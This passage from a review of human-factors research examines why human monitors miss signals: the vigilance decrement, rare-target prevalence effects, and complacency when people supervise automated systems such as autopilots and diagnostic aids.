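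Fraulini and colleagues published a reply the next year, objecting mainly that lures turn a task with two kinds of event into one with three. An observer might then use one criterion to separate objects from lures and another to separate lures from signals, and there are three distances between the curves to measure, of which Thomson and colleagues looked at only one. Fraulini and colleagues also point out that a false-alarm rate near zero distorts the measure of the criterion as well as d′, since both are calculated from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. So nobody can dismiss a loss of sensitivity because false alarms are near zero and then accept a change of criterion from the same data.

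That last point is correct, but this experiment used lures to raise false alarms above the floor, so the point counts more against older studies. Fraulini and colleagues also doubted a 12-minute task that people did online, wherever they liked, but the laboratory version, which two of them helped to run, also produced a decline. The reply argues that sensitivity falls too, without denying that criteria become stricter.

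A large 2021 study by Luna and colleagues provides some of the best support for Thomson's argument. People had to notice when an arrow appeared slightly above or below its usual place. Sensitivity seemed to fall during the session only among people whose false alarms were close to zero, and not among those who began with a fairly high false-alarm rate.

The floor on false alarms cannot explain every result. Most of Mackworth and Taylor's conditions in 1963 produced plenty of false alarms, and in Parasuraman's first experiment people rated their confidence after every sound, which gave him far more than a handful. Lapses could have lowered d′ in both studies, but neither was designed to detect lapses.

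The formula used to calculate sensitivity also affects how badly the floor distorts a result. In 2021 McCarley, Yamani and Gyles simulated observers whose true sensitivity they knew. They tested A′, which Luna and colleagues had used and which many researchers prefer because it supposedly does not assume bell curves. A′ dropped whenever the criterion moved away from neutral in either direction, even though the simulated observers could discriminate as well as before. Another measure, which first adds a half to each count, worked well when false-alarm rates were near zero.

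Another solution is to design a task that reveals the causes. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, recommended one in which pictures appear one after another and a few stay on screen slightly longer than the rest. Earlier researchers had found that detection in this task drops within three minutes, so an experimenter can produce the decrement several times in one sitting. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, then ran a version in which 10% of the pictures lasted 2.04 seconds and the others 1.64. Participants had to answer "short" or "long" for every picture, so the researchers could count how often they failed to answer.

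Hits and false alarms both fell over blocks of about five minutes. The criterion became stricter, and sensitivity (d′) showed no reliable change. People also left more trials unanswered, but this did not account for the change in criterion. Even this design may miss some lapses, because a person who is not paying attention can keep pressing "short" out of habit.

### Separating the causes with curves

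An observer's performance depends on at least four things: sensitivity, the criterion, the lapse rate, and how often the observer guesses "yes" during a lapse. Gyles and colleagues point out that no formula can recover four unknowns from just two numbers, hits and false alarms. Researchers can get the additional data they need from each observer by varying the strength of the signals.

The share of "yes" answers usually rises with signal strength along an S-shaped curve, called a psychometric curve. A stricter criterion moves the whole curve to the right, because the observer needs a stronger signal to answer "yes". Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve. An observer who misses 5% of unmistakable signals was probably not looking 5% of the time, and no change in criterion or sensitivity would produce that pattern.

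*Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) applied this method to 99 young adults, comparing the first and last four minutes of a visual task. Sensitivity fell, the criterion became stricter and lapses increased. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* (Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez, 2022) then applied the method to existing data from 553 people, including participants in Luna's arrow task. The earlier analysis had suggested that sensitivity fell, but the curves showed a stricter criterion and more lapses instead.

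McCarley and Yamani's later work also gives reason to doubt that sensitivity falls. With Gyles, they ran an online task in which people judged the separation between two marks (*Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, 2023). *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports a similar task with 356 people, under conditions chosen to expose any loss of sensitivity. The marks appeared in moving visual noise 40 times a minute, and people had to compare each separation with a fixed standard. Parasuraman had found a loss of sensitivity under similar demands on memory and speed, but the new data gave decisive evidence that sensitivity did not fall. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study that had seemed to show a loss of sensitivity and traced the apparent loss to a badly specified statistical model.

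Gyles and colleagues tested whether the same changes happen when people judge meaning rather than appearance. They asked 180 people to imagine guarding a computer network. Four three-digit readings appeared every 1.5 seconds. Single readings were unreliable, so people had to estimate whether the average of the four was too high. Attacks made up 20% of the events, and the watch lasted 12 minutes.

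The estimated lapse rate rose from 5% in the first four minutes to 7% in the last four, and people became less likely to guess "attack" during a lapse. But they also got better at estimating the average, presumably through practice. These changes were small and partly cancelled each other out, so the hit rate stayed almost flat. The criterion did not change.

| Study | Judgment | Criterion | Lapses | Sensitivity |
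|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarley and Yamani | Visual signal | Stricter | More | Lower |
| Román-Caballero and colleagues | Position of an arrow | Stricter | More | No clear change |
| *Psychometric curves reveal changes* | Separation of two marks | Stricter | More | Unclear |
| *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* | Separation of two marks | Stricter | More | Unchanged |
| Gyles and colleagues | Average of four numbers | Unchanged | More | Higher |

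McCarley's group has since built these ideas into computational models, which simulate an observer event by event. The simulated observer in the network study is either attentive or inattentive. When attentive, it estimates the evidence, with some random error, and compares the estimate with a cutoff. When inattentive, it guesses. Researchers adjust the error, the cutoff, the rate of lapses into inattention and the guessing rate until the simulated answers match the real ones. *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* extends the method to a display where a mark can be too far to either side, so the observer needs two cutoffs. Detection fell during that task, and in the fitted model, this fall came from stricter cutoffs, more lapses and a change in guessing. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* offers this kind of model as an alternative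 to resource theory. Its advantage is that it makes numerical predictions that can be tested.

### How much is settled

Observers become less willing to report signals as a watch goes on. Researchers have found this since the 1960s with many displays and several methods, and according to Gyles and colleagues it appears to account for most of the fall in detection. The evidence that lapses increase is newer but consistent. In a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) also attributed most of the decrement to these two causes.

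Researchers still have not settled whether sensitivity falls. The average of 0.73 from See and colleagues' meta-analysis is probably too high, since the studies behind it rarely allowed for lapses and some may have had too few false alarms. But the newer experiments that found no loss were mostly short, whereas Parasuraman's lasted 45 minutes, and a 12-minute experiment would miss a loss that takes half an hour to develop. *The vigilance decrement* rejects the idea that sensitivity never falls and calls for repeating the comparisons between kinds of task with methods that rule out false losses.

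The theories are less settled than the measurements. Expectancy is a good explanation for a stricter criterion, as wandering attention is for lapses. Resource theory has lost much of its support if sensitivity seldom falls, but mental fatigue could still cause the lapses. A curve or a model can show that someone stopped attending, but not whether they were tired, bored or thinking about something else.

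The dispute over sensitivity may matter less for people who supervise automation than it does in the laboratory. Sensitivity has fallen mainly in tasks with fast events and hard comparisons. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that when events are slow and signals brief, the criterion changes but d′ does not. Supervising an autopilot that makes a decision every few minutes is a slow task, so the supervisor is more likely to dismiss a doubtful reading, or not to be looking at it, than to have lost the ability to see that it is wrong.

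## Why are rare signals missed more often than common ones?

Even a fresh, attentive observer can miss a signal because signals of that kind are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. As signals become a smaller share of what people inspect, people miss a larger share of them. Unlike the vigilance decrement, which develops during a watch, the prevalence effect can be at full strength from early on.

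In *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) found that people detected a larger percentage of signals, and gave more false alarms, when signals were more common. Five groups each watched about 1,200 rows of disks over 40 minutes. Signals made up 2%, 6%, 18%, 24% or 36% of the rows, depending on the group, so the number of signals ranged from about 24 to about 430. Criteria also became stricter during the watch, but all the groups watched for the same time, so time on watch can't explain the difference between them.

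The effect became widely known through *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), which imitated the work of airport baggage screeners. People looked for tools in pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

In another experiment, Wolfe and colleagues mixed common and rare objects in the same search. People missed 11% of the objects that appeared in 44% of the pictures, 25% of those that appeared in 10%, and 52% of those that appeared in 1%. They missed the rarest objects this often even though they were finding something in nearly half of the pictures. So an operator who deals with frequent minor faults may still be likely to miss a rare kind of failure.

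When signals are rare, people see fewer of them in total and so have less chance to learn what they look like. Wolfe and colleagues found that this did not explain their results. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested the same explanation with driving scenes. Sixteen drivers watched clips from dashboard cameras, each a third of a second long, and said whether they had seen a hazard such as a braking car or an animal on the road. In one session, 220 of 440 clips contained a hazard, and people missed 18.2% of the hazards. In the other, 20 of 500 did, and people missed 39.7%. The researchers then looked at only the first 40 clips of the first session, which contained about 20 hazards, as many as the whole other session. People had missed 18.9% of those, so the number of hazards they had been shown made almost no difference.

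### The best criterion for a rare signal

An observer who wants to make as few errors as possible should miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare. David Green and John Swets set out the general theory behind this in 1966.

Suppose that a share p of events are signals, and that an event gives the observer an amount of evidence x. Write S(x) for how likely that evidence is if the event is a signal, and N(x) for how likely it is if the event is not. Staying silent is a mistake only if the event is a signal, so its expected cost is proportional to p × S(x) × the cost of a miss. Reporting is a mistake only if the event is not a signal, so its expected cost is proportional to (1 − p) × N(x) × the cost of a false alarm. The observer should report when silence would cost more, which is when S(x)/N(x) is greater than

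β* = [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

This is the rule for the best β that Gawron gives, with the gains from correct answers counted as part of the costs of errors. To convert it to the criterion c, measure the evidence from the midpoint between the two bell curves, so that the signal curve is centred at d′/2 and the non-signal curve at −d′/2. The ratio of their heights at x is then e raised to the power d′x. Setting that equal to β* gives

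c = ln β*/d′

The observer misses the signals whose evidence falls below c. Their share is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of c − d′/2. For an observer with a d′ of 3, the results are:

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | β* | c | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 1 | 0 | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | Equal | 9 | 0.73 | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | Equal | 99 | 1.53 | 51% | 0.1% |
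| 1% | 99 times as high | 1 | 0 | 7% | 7% |

The observer is equally good at telling signals from non-signals in every row. At 1% prevalence, 10,000 events include 100 signals. With the strict criterion, the observer misses 51 of them and gives 12 false alarms, for a total of 63 errors. Keeping the neutral criterion would reduce the misses to 7 but raise the false alarms to about 660.

Missing half of the signals is therefore the best policy if all errors are equally bad, but a terrible one if a miss means an undetected bomb and a false alarm means opening a suitcase. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that exactly offsets the rarity of signals, and the observer should go back to missing only 7%. The observer would then raise about seven false alarms for every signal detected, which may be too many for a busy security checkpoint.

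People miss a larger share of signals as signals become rarer, but the rise is less steep than in the equal-cost rows of the table. Miss rates in the baggage experiment were 7%, 16% and 30%, compared with 7%, 22% and 51% in the table. This comparison is rough because d′ in the experiment may not have been 3. The road study allows a better comparison because it measured d′, which was 2.53 in the rare-hazard session. Its drivers had a c of 0.24 when half of the clips contained hazards and 0.99 when 4% did. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, the best values would have been 0 and about 1.26. The drivers therefore moved their criterion in the right direction by about 60% of the ideal amount. They may have given extra weight to misses, or they may have adjusted too little.

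### A stricter criterion

The change in criterion is the best-established part of the prevalence effect. In the road study, false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4% as misses rose, and sensitivity (d′) did not change reliably. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, each between a prevalence of about 50% and one of 30% or less. On average, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence, a very large difference, while sensitivity did not differ reliably. The true shift is probably somewhat smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and usable data were available for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

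People need some way to learn that signals are rare, and feedback after every answer is an effective one. In the road study, drivers saw "correct" or "incorrect" after each clip. A new group that got no feedback showed almost no prevalence effect, missing 26.6% of hazards at low prevalence and 23.6% at high prevalence. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compared prevalences of 80% and 20% in a search for a letter T among Ls. With feedback, people missed a larger share of the Ts when Ts were rare. Without feedback, their miss rate did not change reliably, and they gave more false alarms when Ts were rare.

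Cox suggests that people who keep answering "no" without feedback begin to suspect they are missing something, and so become more willing to say "yes". A 2018 study by Levari and colleagues had already shown this shift in a simpler task. People sorted coloured dots, and as blue dots became rarer, they started calling ambiguous purple dots blue.

Feedback strengthens the prevalence effect, but the effect also occurs without it. The meta-analysis found that people's criterion changed more in studies with feedback after every trial than in studies with none. But in one experiment without feedback, described below, misses tripled as signals became rare. The researchers showed the prevalence on the screen before each set of pictures, so people didn't have to work it out.

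Knowing about the effect does not seem to prevent it. Kosovicheva and colleagues told one group of drivers that people often miss rare events and asked them to look carefully for the hazards. This group's results did not differ reliably from those of an uninformed group. Across the two groups, people missed 36.6% of hazards at 10% prevalence and 56.9% at 1%. The 1% figure is imprecise because each person saw only five hazards at that prevalence, so a single miss changed that person's rate by 20 percentage points.

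### Searches that end too soon

People who stop searching early may miss a signal because they never look at it, whatever their criterion for reporting one. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that each correct "nothing there" response encourages people to end the next search a little sooner. When almost none of the pictures contain a tool, people end up stopping before they would usually have found one. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, later varied prevalence and found that both the criterion and the time people took to say "no" changed with it. They concluded that rarity separately affects how much evidence people require about each object and how long they search.

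Eye tracking supports this. In a study by Peltier and Becker where signals appeared in 10% of trials, people had never looked directly at the signal in 76% of their misses. In the rest, they had looked at it but failed to recognise it. But making people search for longer may not be enough. In one experiment by Wolfe and others, people who were given "speeding tickets" for answering too fast slowed down but still missed many rare signals.

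Stopping early also cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect appears even when there is no search to stop. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) had people watch 24 letter-like shapes drift across a screen for 24 minutes. New shapes kept arriving as old ones left, and people pressed a key only when they saw the letter they were looking for. It appeared in either 10% or 40% of six-second periods. Other people searched still pictures of the same shapes, with a new picture every six seconds whether or not they had answered.

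Across both displays, people detected 48.4% of the more common letters and 43.5% of the rarer ones, and the drop was about the same for moving shapes as for still ones. This drop was much smaller than in the baggage experiment, but the difference in prevalence was also smaller and people got no feedback. Detection was worst when the letters were both rare and moving, at 37.3%.

Becker and colleagues think the effect arises partly before people look directly at anything. On their account, the visual system roughly rates how much each item in view resembles the signal, and people look closely only at items rated above some threshold. Rarity raises the threshold, so people inspect fewer items even if they never stop watching. This remains an inference because the researchers did not track eye movements in these experiments. But most detections of moving letters were near the middle of the screen,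 which suggests that people watched passively, keeping their eyes there and waiting for letters to come to them.

### Pressing the wrong key

Some misses happen because people press the wrong key out of habit. A person who has pressed "no" fifty times in a row may press it again just as they notice the target. Fleck and Mitroff tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). Twenty young adults searched 1,400 pictures for tools, without feedback. Half of them could reverse their previous answer by pressing an extra key during the next picture.

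| Prevalence | Misses, no correction allowed | Misses before corrections | Misses after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Misses tripled as tools became rare when people had no key, but the differences that remained with the key were no larger than chance could explain. People used the key almost entirely to correct misses, so they were not just reversing answers at random. Those without the key also slowed down after missing a rare tool, although nobody had told them they had missed it. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had usually noticed the tool but answered too fast. They did not expect this to explain misses in radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray rather than a few seconds.

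Michael Van Wert, Wolfe and colleagues replied with three experiments on realistic X-ray images of luggage, in which letting people correct their answers did not remove the prevalence effect. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* likewise notes that correction made only a marginal difference in later studies with difficult searches. Kosovicheva and colleagues asked their drivers after every clip whether they wanted to change their answer, and the drivers still missed 34.1% of rare hazards and 18.0% of common ones.

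The disagreement probably arises because some displays were harder to search than others. Fleck and Mitroff's tools were separate objects on a white background, so people who pressed the wrong key could recognise the tool a moment later and correct their response. A person who overlooks a weapon in a cluttered suitcase doesn't know there is an error to correct. Hasty key presses can account for most of the prevalence effect in quick, easy searches, but not in harder ones.

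### Very rare signals and professional searchers

Laboratories can't easily study signals much rarer than 1%, because people would have to inspect thousands of pictures to see a handful. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this problem by analysing millions of searches from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players search X-rayed bags for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players detected those only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

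Detection fell roughly in line with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. Similarly, in the formula for the best criterion, each further tenfold drop in prevalence raises c by about 2.3/d′ when signals are rare, or 0.77 for an observer with a d′ of 3. That resemblance doesn't show that a stricter criterion caused the misses in the game, because players had also had little practice with the rarest items. Unlike the road study, a comparison between items can't separate the effect of rarity from that of unfamiliarity.

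Mitroff points out that professional searchers look for similarly rare targets. About one mammogram in 100 or 200 shows cancer, and any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer.

Training does not remove the effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that trained screeners miss rare targets too. The meta-analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far rarity shifted their criterion.

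In the study closest to real work, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested expert radiologists during ordinary breast cancer screening, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in a set of test cases (*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, 2013). Six radiologists later read all 100 test cases in a single session, in which half the cases showed cancer, and missed only 12% of the same cancers. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe estimated that rarity might account for about half of the cancers missed in screening.

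That estimate depends on prevalence being the only important difference between the two settings. Radiologists in a test session also know that it is a test and that a false alarm won't bring a healthy woman back for more examinations, and both could make them more willing to report cancer. In a large 2003 study, Gur and colleagues found no significant effect of prevalence on how accurately radiologists detected disease. The two results may be compatible, since radiologists can become stricter about reporting cancer without getting worse at telling diseased tissue from healthy tissue.

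### Watching a continuous process

Most of these experiments show people one picture at a time and ask for an answer, but someone supervising an autopilot or a chemical plant sees a continuous display and acts only when something seems wrong. The habit of pressing "no" can't cause misses in that job unless the operator has to approve each of the machine's actions separately. Ending a search too soon also has no exact equivalent, though an operator can glance at a panel too briefly or check too few dials.

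The effect occurs despite these differences. Baddeley and Colquhoun's observers responded only to signals, as did the people who watched Becker's drifting letters. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* (Paavola and Moore, 2025), people watched up to 20 disks fading in and out, a task inspired partly by the work of lifeguards. The signal was a disk that stayed faint for longer than usual. The effect appeared here too, even though the signals described as rare had a probability of 25%.

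A stricter criterion should matter less when a failure stays on the display and grows, because rarity increases misses most for signals that are hard to tell from normal variation. At 1% prevalence, if misses and false alarms are equally bad, the ideal observer misses 51% of signals at a d′ of 3 but only about 6% at a d′ of 5. A pilot who expects the autopilot to hold altitude might dismiss an error of 30 feet but still react to one of 300.

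Feedback may lead operators to demand too much evidence before they treat something as a failure. When they investigate a doubtful reading and find nothing wrong, they learn at once that it was a false alarm, but when they ignore an early sign of trouble, they may learn of the mistake much later, or never if the automation corrects the fault. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers learn in the same way, by noticing each time they brake unnecessarily.

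The size of the effect is harder to generalize to real automation than its direction, partly because prevalence in a continuous process depends on how researchers divide the process into events. Few of the studies in the meta-analysis tested a prevalence below 1%, and most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, while a reliable autopilot can go thousands of hours without a failure. If misses and false alarms are equally bad and d′ is 3, an ideal observer would miss 79% of signals at a prevalence of one in a thousand. Whether real operators become that reluctant to report a signal depends on how bad they think a miss would be and how often they look at the display.

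## Do people miss the failures of automation they have seen work well?

A monitor's criterion matters only for evidence the monitor has looked at, and people who have seen a machine work well may not look. People in aviation called this complacency before anyone had measured it. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, quotes the definition that NASA's incident-reporting system uses, a self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Experimenters can't observe that state of mind directly, so they first counted missed failures, and some later recorded how often people checked.

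### Software that watches the gauges

Much of the early evidence comes from a flight-simulation battery that NASA published in 1990, in which one person does three tasks at once on a single screen. In the tracking task, they use a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre of a window. In the fuel task, they keep two main tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, and pumps occasionally fail. In the monitoring task, they watch four temperature and pressure gauges whose pointers normally wobble a little around the middle of the scale. In a malfunction, a pointer starts to wobble around another point, and the person has to press the key for that gauge.

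Raja Parasuraman, who had earlier linked falling sensitivity to memory load, used the battery to test whether steady automation makes people worse at watching the gauges. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people. In the main experiment, 24 adults each did four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier technical report, describes that experiment in more detail.

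These people did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while software monitored the gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the software detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice it and press the key. Only these missed malfunctions were automation failures.

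Some people used software with constant reliability, which caught either 14 of every 16 malfunctions (87.5%) or 9 of every 16 (56%). For the others, the software alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. In a half-hour session, the better constant software therefore missed 6 malfunctions and the worse missed 21, while the alternating software missed 11 or 16, depending on which level came first. The two kinds of software failed equally often on average, so the frequency of failures can't explain a difference between constant and alternating software.

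The two groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. After that, people with the alternating software detected more failures in every ten-minute block. Their detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant software stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off, so people had to detect all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. Those who had worked with constant software improved but did not catch up with the others.

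Parasuraman and his co-workers borrowed an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer. If people first meet a device in one setting, and it behaves the same way every time after that, they form a view of it early and stop questioning that view. They don't settle on a view if the software's behavior keeps changing.

One result doesn't fit this explanation well. When the software's reliability stayed constant, people detected about the same share of its failures whether it caught 87.5% or 56% of the malfunctions. Yet people with the less reliable software faced seven failures every ten minutes, rather than two, which gave them plenty of evidence that it was poor. The groups were small enough to hide a moderate difference, but the result suggests that people responded more to how consistent the software was than to how good it was.

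In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch. They detected the software's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. So in this task battery, people detected failures poorly only when the software's reliability was constant and they also had other tasks to do.

### One failure in half an hour

Software that misses one malfunction in eight is far less reliable than any an airline would use. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, came closer to real conditions by including only one failure in each 30-minute session, in either the first or last ten minutes. The 36 students were in three groups. One group did all three flight tasks with the gauges automated, another only watched the automated gauges, and the third did a simple visual vigilance task. Everyone first practised without automation.

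| Group | Detected in manual practice | Detected in the sessions | Late failures compared with early ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauges, tracking and fuel | 83% | 58% | Fewer people detected them |
| Gauges only | 100% | 88% | No difference |
| Simple visual task | 83% | 42% | Fewer people detected them |

People with three tasks missed 42% of failures, compared with 17% during practice. They also missed failures more often late in the session, so a vigilance decrement can appear even when there is only one signal to miss. The students who watched only the gauges missed 12% and showed no decrement.

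The comparison with practice is the weakest part of the experiment. Practice came first, when people were fresh, so automation was not the only thing that changed afterwards. The paper's count of people who missed a signal in practice also doesn't match its percentages. With only one failure per session, each rate is based on so few observations that one more miss would shift it by several percentage points.

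People did worst on the simple visual task, even though they had nothing else to do, so competing work can't be the only reason people miss a single rare signal. The four moving pointers on the gauges may have held people's attention better than the plainer display. Martin Loeb and John Binford had used the same basic design in 1970, giving listeners only one change in a sound to detect per session. Neither those listeners nor the students doing the simple task had any automation to trust, so studies like these are evidence about rarity and boredom, not complacency.

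In 1989, Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone had people watch a simulated air traffic control radar screen for aircraft on conflicting paths, with or without a computer aid that pointed out the conflicts. They expected people with the aid to be worse at finding the conflicts it missed, but found no convincing sign of such complacency. This may be because the participants had only one job. Parasuraman's second experiment suggests that people with one reasonably engaging job tend to keep looking. The supervisors in Gouraud's experiment, who caught about nine in ten of an autopilot's errors, also had little else to do.

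In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested software with more realistic reliability. In two experiments, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several automated displays for failures. They monitored worse as reliability rose, and very badly at realistic levels. They also got worse with experience of the system, and did worst on displays that demanded the most thought. Part of the work tested whether people would detect a single failure over three sessions. Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, appears to describe the same two experiments. Bailey also found that people who said they trusted and used automation more were worse monitors overall.

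These results seem to contradict the 1993 finding that detection was equally poor at 56% and 87.5% reliability. Perhaps going from poor to mediocre reliability affects detection less than going from mediocre to nearly perfect reliability. The cause is harder to identify because more reliable software fails less often, and the prevalence effect alone would then raise the miss rate, even if people trusted the software no more. Trust also rose with reliability, so trust and misses could rise together without one causing the other. The comparison between constant and alternating software avoids this problem because both groups encountered the same number of failures on average.

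### Where the attention goes

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), the most influential review of this research, centers on the idea that complacency depends on how people divide their attention. In the tracking task, the circle drifts away as soon as someone neglects the joystick, so they have to keep attending to it. Neglecting an automated gauge has no such immediate effect. A person with both jobs gradually gives more attention to the manual one, and each time they neglect the gauge and nothing bad happens, neglecting it seems safer. Noticing a failure makes neglecting it seem less safe. How far attention shifts depends on the person, the workload and how the automation behaves.

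This account explains why the same software produced many misses in one of Parasuraman's experiments and few in the other. Eye tracking also supports it, since Metzger and Parasuraman reported in 2005 that operators who missed failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Poor placement of the gauges doesn't seem to be the reason, because people were still complacent when two groups of researchers moved the automated gauges to the centre of the screen in 1997. Distraction by another task is also the most common reason given in pilots' incident reports for a failure to monitor.

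But if people shift attention from the gauges to their manual tasks, they should do those tasks better. In the 1992 report, people with constant software missed many more failures than people with alternating software, yet their tracking and fuel management were no better. Perhaps the extra attention didn't help because they were already tracking as well as they could. Or perhaps some of it went to no task, as in Gouraud's study, where supervisors spent nearly half of the last ten minutes thinking about something unrelated.

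Gawron describes a 2001 experiment by Prinzel and colleagues that raises the same difficulty. Forty students filled in a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure proneness to complacency, based on attitudes to automation, and then did the three flight tasks. Students with above-average scores were worse at detecting failures of the automated gauges, as expected, but they were also worse at tracking, which they did by hand. Their scores correlated at 0.71 with a measure of everyday slips, such as failing to notice road signs, and at 0.60 with a tendency to get bored. The questionnaire may therefore identify inattentive people as much as trusting ones.

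### How often should a person check?

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that none of this shows complacency. To call people complacent is to say they check less than they should. If a machine rarely fails and people have other work, they ought to check it rarely, and then they will sometimes miss a failure through no fault of their own. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out the best rate of checking and show that people checked less often than that, not just that they missed failures.

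In the 1992 experiment, the better constant software left two failures in every 600 seconds, and each stayed on the gauges for ten seconds. A failure was therefore present for 20 seconds in every 600, compared with 70 for the worse software. If a glance at the gauges always reveals a failure that is present, and people leave at least ten seconds between glances, each glance had 1 chance in 30 of finding a failure with the better software and about 1 in 9 with the worse.

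Each glance also takes the eyes off the tracking task, which has some cost. A glance is worthwhile if

(chance of finding a failure) × (value of catching it) > cost of the glance

If catching a failure is worth the effort of 50 glances, people should glance at the gauges every ten seconds with either version of the software. If it is worth only 20 glances, people with the worse software should still do that, but people with the better software should never look, even though they would then miss every failure.

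The researchers did not set a penalty for missing a failure or tracking the circle poorly. They told participants to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks because software was handling the gauges. They also warned that the software was not completely reliable and that participants had to deal with whatever it missed. A participant could reasonably have concluded that the gauges were the lowest priority.

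Failures that stay until someone finds them lead to a similar result. Suppose they occur λ times a minute on average, each check costs k, and an undiscovered failure does h worth of damage every minute. Someone who checks every T minutes pays k/T a minute for the checks. A failure lasts T/2 minutes on average before the next check, so the damage comes to about λhT/2 a minute. The total is lowest when

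T = √(2k/λh)

For example, suppose each minute of an undetected failure is twice as bad as having to make one check. If a failure occurs every 100 minutes on average, the best interval between checks is 10 minutes. If a failure occurs every 10,000 minutes, the best interval is 100 minutes. Suppose also that an experimenter counts a failure as missed if nobody reports it within 20 minutes. The person who checks every 10 minutes misses none, while the person who checks every 100 minutes misses 80%, even though both are checking at the best interval.

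The formula also shows that if failures are a hundred times rarer but do a hundred times as much damage, the best interval between checks doesn't change, so their rarity doesn't justify checking less often. Pilots and reactor operators may face such failures, but a student who loses nothing by missing a failure does not.

The main experiments of the 1990s don't meet Moray and Inagaki's standard. Parasuraman's group counted detections, and neither the 1993 experiments nor the single-failure study set an ideal rate of checking. Bailey and Scerbo's results have the same weakness. The objection is strongest for their most reliable software, because people had the least reason to check it.

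The comparison between constant and alternating software answers part of the objection. Both groups had the same instructions and, on average, the same number of failures. The people with alternating software detected far more of them and did no worse at tracking and fuel management. If the others could have done the same without working harder or doing worse at the manual tasks, they were checking too little, regardless of how much a failure mattered. But with just 24 people, the study could have missed a small difference in the manual tasks, and the people with alternating software may have worked harder.

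### Recording the checks

A better test needs a record of what people checked. Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin got one by simulating the life-support system of a space capsule. The system automatically keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits until one of nine faults occurs. An automated aid then gives a diagnosis, and the operator orders a repair. The readings that would confirm or refute the diagnosis are hidden until the operator clicks on them, and each stays visible for ten seconds. Most diagnoses take two to four particular readings to verify, so the researchers can compare the readings each operator opened with the ones needed.

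Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, summarise two studies with this simulation that Bahner and colleagues published in 2008. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of people followed it in one study and 75% in the other. Most of those who followed it had not opened all the readings they needed to check it, and they had tended to skip readings with earlier diagnoses too. Only a minority of the people who had checked everything followed the wrong diagnosis. People who had never seen the aid fail in training were more likely to rely on it without checking.

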